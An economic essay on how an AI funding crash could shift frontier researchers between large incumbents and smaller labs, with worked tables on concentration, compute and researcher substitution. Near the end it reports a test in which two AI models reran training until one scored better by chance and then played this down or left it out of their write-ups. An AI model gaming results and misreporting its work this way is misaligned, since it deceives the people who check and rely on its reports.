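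Doctorow expects an AI crash to leave cheap chips, open models that anyone can run, and "skilled applied statisticians looking for work". He thinks small teams could improve the open models quickly, because the companies that released them had little reason to make them efficient while investors rewarded heavy spending. Salon (2026) reports that he similarly argues in his 2026 book that the technology will survive in some form even if the bubble bursts.

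If he is right, researchers who lost their jobs would have some resources to work with outside the large firms. How many could work there depends on the companies' revenue, the chips and the models.

Doctorow's revenue figure is out of date. He wrote in October 2025 that the whole industry took in about $45 billion a year, and that he would not be surprised if no large "foundation model" stayed online after the crash. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A company with that much revenue can still go bankrupt, but somebody would probably take over its models and keep serving its customers. The new owner would need at least some of the researchers.

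Doctorow and Kshirsagar disagree about the chips. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, because they wear out and better ones replace them. If the crash came in 2027, he writes, a data centre full of two-year-old Nvidia H100s would be "comparatively worthless" to a new competitor. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash to keep buying new chips. But Doctorow also says the chips last only two or three years, which makes fibre-optic cable an odd comparison.

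Both could be right about different researchers. Suppose, using invented prices, that a new chip costs $40,000 and a used one that works a third as fast costs $4,000. With $4 million, a start-up could buy 100 new chips or 1,000 used ones, which would do as much work as about 333 new ones. If each chip drew the same power, every calculation on the used chips would take three times as much electricity. The used chips could still be a bargain for a team that tested ideas on small models for a year or two, though the team would soon need to replace them. They would not help much with training a frontier model, which takes a very large number of fast chips working together.

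Open models are the strongest part of the argument because they do not wear out. Kshirsagar calls them the main counterweight to the large firms' power, and Chatham House notes that some funders are already turning to cheaper open-source alternatives. A few engineers can adapt an open model without paying to train their own.

Doctorow's account therefore fits AI workers in general much better than frontier researchers, who would probably have to give up training the most capable models. The exception would be a slump so deep that nobody could afford advanced chips, and Doctorow predicts one lasting a generation. Incumbents would then lose most of their advantage in compute, but new companies would also struggle to pay anyone.

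### Three ways a crash could happen

The argument for concentration is strongest in the first scenario, a *start-up funding freeze*, in which venture funding stops but large firms stay profitable. Young labs lay people off or close, and the large firms can hire whomever they want. Inventors at small American firms faced something similar after banking deregulation, and they moved to larger employers.

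In an *industry-wide cut*, share prices fall and large firms also reduce their AI budgets. The closest precedent is the dot-com crash, when AT&T Labs and Lucent reduced their research staff and many of AT&T's best-known scientists moved to universities.

The share prices of late 2026 look more like the beginning of an industry-wide cut than of a funding freeze. On 4 December, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%. Nvidia lost 7.8%, and Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, reached its lowest price in more than three years. Most US shares outside technology rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), as investors questioned whether AI could earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres. Their doubts were evidently about AI rather than the whole economy, although Nvidia had the separate problem that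 it was expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

A fall in share prices doesn't force an incumbent to dismiss researchers. Google's shares could halve without reducing its advertising income. The effect on its researchers would depend on whether managers responded by cutting research.

The remaining possibility is a *single-lab failure*, in which one major lab runs out of money while the others stay healthy. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because of its size and need for cash. It expects to spend almost $280 billion more than it takes in through 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRadar's *The AI bubble could burst without killing ChatGPT*. Its revenue barely grew in October and November 2026 and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

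Nvidia's troubles in November suggest that OpenAI could not fail without taking others down with it. Nvidia finances data centres built around its chips, and The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down* notes that this now risks hurting the whole sector. After Huang resigned, the Wall Street Journal expected his temporary replacement to rein in Nvidia's investments in start-ups. Gary Marcus (2026) quoted that report in *Game over, man* and concluded that the bubble had burst.

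Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later and shares rallied, but the recovery lasted about a day. On 25 November, Nvidia was down 7% in early trading, the memory makers Micron and Sandisk were down 9% and 10%, and Anthropic had slipped below its offer price, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026). If one executive's departure can unsettle so many companies, the collapse of a customer as large as OpenAI would probably have a larger effect. A young lab with few customers and small debts could fail alone, but a failure at OpenAI would be more likely to lead to cuts across the industry.

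### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, 600 (60%) at cash-rich incumbents and 400 at externally funded labs. In the single-lab failure, the 400 are split equally among four labs, and one of the labs closes. All the flows below are invented.

| | Start-up funding freeze | Industry-wide cut | Single-lab failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents release | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Labs release | 200 | 100 | 100 |
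| Incumbents hire | 120 | 50 | 40 |
| Labs or new firms hire | 40 | 125 | 50 |
| Researchers who leave the field | 40 | 75 | 10 |
| At incumbents afterwards | 720 | 500 | 640 |
| At labs or new firms afterwards | 240 | 425 | 350 |
| Incumbents' share of researchers still in the field | 75% | 54% | 65% |
| Incumbents' share of the original 1,000 | 72% | 50% | 64% |

The incumbents' share is the number of researchers they end up with divided by the number still in the field. They start with 600, lose those they release and gain those they hire. Their share is therefore (600 + 120) ÷ (1,000 − 40) = 75% in the funding freeze and (600 − 150 + 50) ÷ (1,000 − 75) = 54% in the industry-wide cut.

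In the single-lab failure, the incumbents' share rises from 60% to 65%, even though other labs and new firms hire more of the researchers than the incumbents do, because the labs as a group still lose 50 people. The incumbents' share can never fall if they lose nobody, whatever happens to the people the labs release. Anyone who predicts that a crash will move researchers away from incumbents therefore has to explain why researchers would leave them. Cheap chips and open models give researchers somewhere else to work, but they aren't a reason for Google to dismiss anyone.

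### Which assumptions matter most

The funding freeze scenario assumes that the incumbents hire 120 of the 200 people released. That number may be too high, since Ford and Volkswagen together hired only about a third of Argo's workforce. If the incumbents froze hiring, they would take none of the 120.

| What happens to those 120 people | Incumbents' share of researchers still in the field | Incumbents' share of the original 1,000 |
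|---|---|---|
| Incumbents hire them | 75% | 72% |
| They leave the field | 71% | 60% |
| Other labs or new firms hire them | 62.5% | 60% |

The incumbents' share goes up in every case, so the direction of the result is reliable. But a higher share doesn't necessarily mean that researchers moved to the incumbents. The share rose to 71% because 160 people gave up AI research, while the incumbents hired nobody.

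In the industry-wide cut, the incumbents' final share depends much more on who is hiring. The incumbents and the labs each release a quarter of their researchers (150 of 600 and 100 of 400), so the incumbents' share is still 60% before anyone finds a new job. It falls to 54% only because labs and new firms then hire 125 people while the incumbents hire 50.

That is a lot to expect of labs that have just dismissed 100 people. If they and the new firms could hire only 40, as in the funding freeze, and the other 85 left the field, the incumbents' share would hardly change, at 500 ÷ 840, or just under 60%. It would also hardly change, at exactly 60%, if the incumbents resumed hiring and took on 105 people instead of 50, leaving 70 for everyone else.

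Paying 125 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $125 million a year, about what Mistral raised in its first round. A few investors with cash, or a lab that had raised money before the crash, might manage that. Compute would be harder to fund. New firms could afford to hire most of these researchers only for research that needs little compute, so an industry-wide cut would probably scatter frontier researchers less than AI workers as a whole.

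Concentration also depends on whether the 125 people join one employer or many. Suppose the 600 researchers start evenly spread over four incumbents, and the 400 over four labs. The sum of squared shares, the measure of concentration introduced earlier, is then 0.13. If the labs each release 25 people and one well-funded lab hires all 125, the sum rises to 0.14, because that lab now has 200 researchers and is the largest employer. If the 125 start 25 companies of five people instead, the sum falls to 0.10. The incumbents' share is 54% in both cases, so a lower incumbent share doesn't always mean that researchers have scattered. Anthropic, which went public just before the December sell-off, could be the lab that hires them.

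### Early signs

Large layoffs at technology companies are a poor guide to what will happen to researchers, because a company can cut jobs while moving money towards AI. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in 2026 while planning further investment in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026).

Share prices can also be misleading, because they sometimes fall after researchers leave. When Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google in June, Alphabet's shares fell 5%, and the company lost $264 billion in market value. *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* (Puri, 2026) links the fall to investors' worries about Google's AI strategy after the departures.

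These signs would be more useful:

| Sign | Start-up funding freeze | Industry-wide cut | Single-lab failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms' planned spending on AI | Steady or rising | Falling | Steady |
| Research jobs at large firms | Open | Frozen or cut | Open |
| Funding rounds for young labs | Most fail | Most fail | Healthy labs still raise money |
| Cost of renting AI chips | Falls somewhat | Falls sharply | Falls only if the lab was a big customer |

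Large firms' hiring for the teams that train their next models would distinguish a funding freeze from an industry-wide cut better than failed funding rounds or spending plans would. Failed rounds would probably come first in either case. Spending plans, which companies announce with their quarterly results, are more useful, but a firm could cancel data centres and keep all its researchers, who cost very little by comparison. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in 2025, it kept recruiting for the team that trains its next models. If an incumbent froze that hiring too, it would be strong evidence of an industry-wide cut.

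A lab's best people would probably start to leave before it failed, as the most skilled workers did at failing Swedish firms. Other warning signs would be a cancelled sale of employee shares or a funding round that shrank again. But the loss of a few famous researchers is weak evidence that a lab is failing, since labs lose them in good times too.

In early December 2026, the evidence was mixed. OpenAI was struggling to complete its round at the price it wanted, but it had not run out of money. Investors put the chance of a rise in US interest rates that month at about 95%. Higher rates helped cause the 2022 fall in venture funding and would be hardest on companies that had to raise money. Shares in companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity had fallen sharply, which would fit an industry-wide cut if the incumbents then reduced their budgets. The incumbents' next quarterly results,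 in early 2027, will show whether they have.

### What happens when funding returns

A count of researchers a year after a crash might look quite different from one five years later. The funding freeze described earlier left 720 researchers at incumbents and 240 elsewhere. For the incumbents' share to return to 60%, 144 people, or one in five of their researchers, would have to leave for labs or new firms. If incumbents lost a net 5% of their researchers this way each year, that would take a little over four years. It would be quicker if the 40 people who had left the field returned to join start-ups.

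Unvested equity could slow the move to new labs. Suppose an incumbent's shares fell by 75% and it then hired a researcher with a $2 million stock grant. If the share price fully recovered, the grant would be worth $8 million. People hired during the crash would therefore have the most to lose by leaving just as new labs began to recruit. Some would leave anyway, as Shazeer did when he left Google for the second time.

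It would take less to reverse the scattering. After the industry-wide cut, the incumbents have 500 of the 925 remaining researchers and need 555 to get back to 60%. They could hire the other 55 by taking over a few small companies, some running short of money and others doing well enough to attract an offer. Meta's protein researchers made a similar move, from a start-up to Biohub.

The effect would also depend on how long funding stayed low. Researchers who left Meta in 2023 could join well-funded new labs almost at once, whereas many of the local investors who disappeared in the Depression were never replaced. If AI funding came back within a year or two, many of the researchers who had joined incumbents would still know each other and could leave as a team. After five years, they would have had time to settle into their new jobs, and a new lab would have to catch up with what the incumbents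 had built in the meantime.

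## How would each outcome change the pace of AI progress?

A researcher who moves from a small lab to Google may discover just as much as before, but the discoveries will benefit Google's models instead of the small lab's. *Total research output*, which is everything the field discovers, can therefore change separately from the *capability of the best single model*, which depends on how many of those discoveries one developer knows about and can use.

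Suppose researchers find ten new methods, each of which makes training 10% more efficient. A company that has all ten can train its models about 2.6 times as efficiently (1.1^10). If two companies find five each and keep them secret, each trains only about 1.6 times as efficiently (1.1^5). The field has made the same ten discoveries either way, but the best model is much better when one company has them all. If both companies published everything, they would both reach 2.6, and it would matter much less which company employed which researchers.

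A crash would also slow progress by leaving less money for research. Where researchers end up could reduce that slowdown or make it worse.

### Researchers and compute

Economists use a *production function* to describe how inputs turn into results. The main inputs to AI research are researchers and experimental compute, and the pace of progress depends a lot on how well one can make up for a shortage of the other. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures this. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and a lab responds by using 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. If the lab can't change the ratio at all, σ is zero. It is close to zero for an airline, which can't replace missing pilots with extra planes. Economists call inputs *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

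Suppose one firm has 90 units of compute and 50 researchers, and a group of outsiders has 10 units and another 50 researchers. If σ is zero, output equals the smaller of the two inputs, because each researcher needs one unit of compute and anything left over is useless. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output could be their average. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that falls between these extremes. It multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45, so σ equals 1.

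| | Smaller input (σ = 0) | Middle formula (σ = 1) | Average (perfect substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: firm | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| At the start: total | 60 | 89 | 100 |
| All outsiders join the firm: firm | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| All outsiders join the firm: total | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Half the firm's researchers join the outsiders: firm | 25 | 44 | 57.5 |
| Half the firm's researchers join the outsiders: total | 35 | 75 | 100 |

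Concentration raises the firm's own output by at least a third in every column, so it should improve the best single model whichever formula is right. Its effect on the total ranges from a 50% increase to none at all. (The average is unrealistic at the extreme, because it credits the outsiders' ten units of compute with some output after everyone has left.)

Scattering does the most harm when researchers and compute are complements. If 25 people leave the firm, 65 of its 90 units of compute go unused, and the outsiders can't use the extra people because they were already short of compute.

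Even then, complete concentration isn't the best arrangement. If only 40 of the 50 outsiders join the firm, both the firm and the ten who stay behind use all their compute, and the total reaches 100. If those ten also join, the total falls to 90.

The total would also reach 100 if nobody changed jobs and the outsiders rented the firm's 40 idle units. Output rises because people gain access to more chips, which they can do by joining the firm or by renting. If a crash made chips cheap to rent, outsiders would get some of the benefit of joining an incumbent.

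This assumes that the firm has spare compute. If it had 50 units instead of 90, the 50 new researchers would add nothing to its output, and the total would fall from 60 to 50 because the outsiders' compute would go unused. The repeated fights over compute at Meta suggest that real incumbents may be closer to this case. A crash might relieve the shortage if customers used AI less, or make it worse if incumbents cancelled data centres.

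### Two opposite estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster, or whether a shortage of compute would stop them. In their model, a lab's algorithms improve at this rate:

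θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's existing algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, further improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. F is research effort, and λ, which is at most 1, is a penalty for having many people work on the same thing at once. Effort combines experimental compute K and research labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. The three columns of the table are special cases of this formula. When σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research effort. For example, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a lab with 10 units of compute can't produce more than 20 units of effort, even with a million researchers.

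Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research effort, so they inferred σ from the labs' choices. A lab trying to keep its costs down uses more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and the size of that shift gives σ. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, covering headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices.

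They then estimated σ in two ways, using either raw compute or the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The second method assumes ideas need to be tested at that scale.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
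| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With raw compute, the main estimate is 2.58, so compute can largely replace researchers. With near-frontier experiments, it is about zero, so neither is of much use without the other. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The answers differ because the price of compute fell while frontier models grew. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and employees were substitutes. But the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the models had become so much larger. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

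Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The data for raw compute are better. But adjusting for the size of a lab's models completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem, which is that labs don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, and they admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The raw-compute estimate is also less solid than it looks. They say their checks all give similar results, but one gives 0.89, which would make compute and researchers weak complements. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

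In the invented example, with equal weights and a σ of 2.58, moving every outsider to the firm would raise total output by about 2% and the firm's own output by 38%. With a σ of zero, total output would rise by 50% and the firm's by 80%. The evidence can't narrow this range much, but the leading firm gains a lot more than the field at either end.

Another uncertainty is how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, scattered researchers with a few hundred chips each can still make useful discoveries. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods for which small tests are unreliable. In its hypothetical example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in one of 10^25. A researcher who could only do the smaller run might well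 discard the method.

Some improvements do appear in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and trained small models using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Outsiders with a modest budget could evidently measure both kinds of improvement. But small tests may understate the benefit of designs that help mainly in large models, and this one covers only published methods.

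### Are inventors less productive at incumbents?

In the example so far, a researcher is equally productive everywhere. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. It begins with a theoretical model in which an incumbent hires an inventor to stop a competitor from using the inventor's idea.

Some invented figures illustrate the model. An incumbent's product earns $100 million. An inventor has an idea for a better version that would earn $130 million and cost $50 million to develop. A start-up would develop it, make $80 million and drive the old product off the market. The incumbent would spend $50 million to earn only $30 million more, so it would choose not to develop it. But it would lose its $100 million if the start-up went ahead.

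The incumbent can therefore pay the inventor up to $100 million, while the start-up can pay only up to $80 million. If the incumbent and the inventor have equal bargaining power, the inventor joins the incumbent for $90 million and the idea goes unused. The model predicts that inventors at incumbents will earn more and produce less.

Akcigit and Goldschlag tested this on about 760,000 US inventors, using patents and Census job records from 2000 to 2016. They defined incumbents as firms over 20 years old with at least 1,000 staff, much as the Census study of AI researchers did, and young firms as those less than six years old. Incumbents' share of inventors rose from 49% to 57% over the period, and the rate at which inventors founded companies fell by about 44%.

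Inventors who joined incumbents earned 12.6% more after the move than matched inventors who joined young firms in the same sector and quarter. The matched inventors were close in age and had similar records over the previous four years. Those at incumbents filed about 6% fewer patent applications, and each application received 11% fewer citations. Their patents also cited their employer's earlier patents 38% more often, which suggests they made smaller advances on familiar work.

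Akcigit and Goldschlag compare similar people, but they say that their estimates are not causal. An inventor who wants a quieter life might choose a large company, and researchers could not detect that preference from past patents. The effect on the whole economy also looks modest. By their rough calculation, the shift towards incumbents between 2000 and 2016 was associated with 0.6% more patent applications and 5.3% fewer citations.

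Patents are a particularly poor measure of work on frontier models, because a lab can keep a new training method secret. The patent evidence is also mixed, since large firms filed more patents where the Depression hit hardest but not after banking deregulation.

The model fits frontier AI badly, because the incumbent in it has only one potential competitor and can remove the threat by hiring one person. Google can't do that. If it shelves a better AI model, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably release one, and Google's old product will lose its customers anyway. Since shelving the idea wouldn't protect the old product, Google should develop it whenever it expects to earn back the $50 million. The model fits the years before 2022 better, when Google had little competition for some of its main products. Noam Shazeer's 2023 complaint about "brand risk" at big companies would have made sense in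 that period.

The definitions of young and incumbent firms don't fit AI companies well either. Google is an incumbent, and Meta became one only in 2025, when it turned 21. OpenAI's age falls between the two categories. Anthropic, founded in 2021, still counts as young despite its 5,300 employees. Akcigit and Goldschlag cite their own earlier finding that large young firms have the most influential patents, so a move to Anthropic might not reduce a researcher's output the way a move to an old company would.

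Researchers could still lose productivity at an incumbent for a more ordinary reason, such as the inertia that Jeff Dean described at Google. Suppose the 50 outsiders in the invented example each became 10% less productive when they joined the firm. Under the middle formula, concentration would then raise total output by about 4% instead of 7%. If researchers and compute were perfect complements, this productivity loss would make no difference, because the firm would still have more people than its compute could support.

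### Duplicated work, secrecy and variety

Two labs that don't talk to each other will sometimes test the same idea. If each picks 100 ideas at random from the same list of 400, they will have about 25 in common, so together they will test about 175 different ideas. A single firm with their combined resources could test 200, or about 14% more.

Scattering researchers across small labs wouldn't necessarily reduce the penalty for many people working at once, which Whitfill and Wu call λ. A small lab has less crowding, but separate labs duplicate each other's work without knowing it. Whitfill and Wu haven't yet estimated λ, so nobody can say how large the waste is at frontier labs.

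The labs' secrecy makes duplication worse. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share data on how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures only after OpenAI had released its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that releasing such figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

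METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a stronger example. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to remove information that could speed up other developers.

When labs publish so little, much of what they know can spread only when people change jobs. In the earlier example of two companies with five secret methods each, a company that hires a researcher who knows the other's five may soon use versions of all ten, and the best model improves without any new discovery. This can happen whichever way people move. A researcher who leaves a failing lab for Google brings methods that Google may lack, and one who leaves Google for a start-up helps the start-up catch up.

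Concentrating researchers in fewer labs would speed progress at first by bringing together knowledge from several labs. Afterwards, there would be fewer other labs to learn from. Scattering researchers would help labs behind the frontier more than those at it, so the best model could improve more slowly and its lead could shrink.

A single firm may also try fewer kinds of idea. The calculation about duplicated work assumes that the merged firm would keep testing 200 ideas, but a company with two teams on similar projects can save money by dropping one, as Meta did with its rival language models. This is efficient unless the firm drops the better project, in which case the field can recover only if there is still an independent lab that chose differently. Nobody seems to have a good measure of how much this variety is worth in AI research.

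### When teams break up

An incumbent that takes over a lab gets the benefit of concentration only while the researchers stay. Using US Census records, J. Daniel Kim found that people who join a company through a start-up acquisition are more likely to leave than ordinary recruits. A likely reason is that most of them never chose to work for the buyer.

Recent AI deals have had the same trouble keeping people, including Google's with Shazeer and SpaceX's with xAI. In a crash, people who disliked such a deal would have fewer other offers, so more of them might stay, but probably only until funding returned.

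A company can also break up a successful team without losing all its members. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind dissolved the team behind its protein program AlphaFold, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. Some members, including John Jumper, had left the company, while others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind launched. Many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier.

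The team's research had changed completely, but a count of researchers by employer would barely show the change because many of them still worked for Google or a related company. Meta's protein researchers, by contrast, changed employers twice but kept the same line of research.

Outside scientists expected the loss to be small. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, said the project had achieved what DeepMind set out to do. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said she would have made the same decision. Other groups were already working on the many remaining problems, such as predicting how proteins change shape while they work. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academics use the trained model, and independent researchers had built their own versions. Moult therefore doubted the break-up would slow the work.

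If a frontier lab closed and its researchers spread out, nobody outside could continue developing its secret language model unless the lab released it or someone bought it. A team's break-up slows progress least when the team has published its work and others have enough compute to build on it, both of which were true of AlphaFold.

The AlphaFold case also shows why an incumbent might reassign researchers whose work earns little. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had made AlphaFold widely available for free. This reportedly caused friction at Google because the project brought prestige but little direct revenue. An incumbent under pressure from shareholders would have more reason to move such researchers to commercial projects. Concentration might then speed up work on language models while slowing AI research in biology, and a single figure for "AI progress" would not show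 both effects.

### How much do human researchers still matter?

How much researchers matter depends partly on whether progress comes from better methods or larger training runs. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day as Kaplan that more efficient training had let models improve with the same amount of compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

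This makes good researchers more valuable and lets a lab compete without the world's largest training run. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers still have to test their algorithms, so a scattered researcher would miss compute for experiments more than the chance to train an enormous model.

AI systems now do much of this research themselves. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

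METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up, but Tadepalli argues that experimental compute explains much of it. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Under the middle formula, tripling labour alone multiplies output by 1.8, while tripling both labour and compute triples it. Tadepalli therefore estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. The disagreement is hard for outsiders to resolve because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

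AI that could fully replace researchers would remove much of the reason to hire them, since output would depend on who had the chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labour then equals the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers the lab can afford to run. Suppose the firm in the invented example could run AI systems that did the work of 40 people. With σ at zero, its 50 researchers and the AI would use all 90 units of compute, and the outsiders would still produce 10. If all the outsiders then joined the firm, it would have no spare compute for them, and the total would fall from 100 to 90.

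Partial automation could have the opposite effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that complement one another, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, along with compute for experiments and training. If AI writes the code but can't choose which experiments to run, a researcher who chooses well becomes more valuable, because each good choice directs far more work. An incumbent would then have good reason to compete for frontier researchers during a crash, but less need for engineers whose work AI could do.

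*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can complete a whole research project. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen.

Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and accounting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then downplayed this or left it out of their write-ups.

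Because of those misleading reports, a person has to check the work, which takes up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. But this was a single task, and AI can speed up research a great deal without completing a project alone. The results don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where people were still in charge.

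AI's abilities are also changing faster than researchers can design tests for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how many hours skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For the best public models, the figure had reached up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers a program can check, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, and were improving at tasks that are hard to score.

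If that rate continued for 18 months, the length would double five times, to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The rate might not hold through a crash, because there would be less money for better models. Still, frontier researchers would probably be essential if a crash came in early 2027, but might not be if it came in late 2028.

Outsiders could judge this better if labs published more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their compute. With those figures from several labs over a few years, economists could estimate σ without assuming that experiments always use a third of training compute. They could also see whether the incumbents were short of people or chips, and so whether more researchers would help them.
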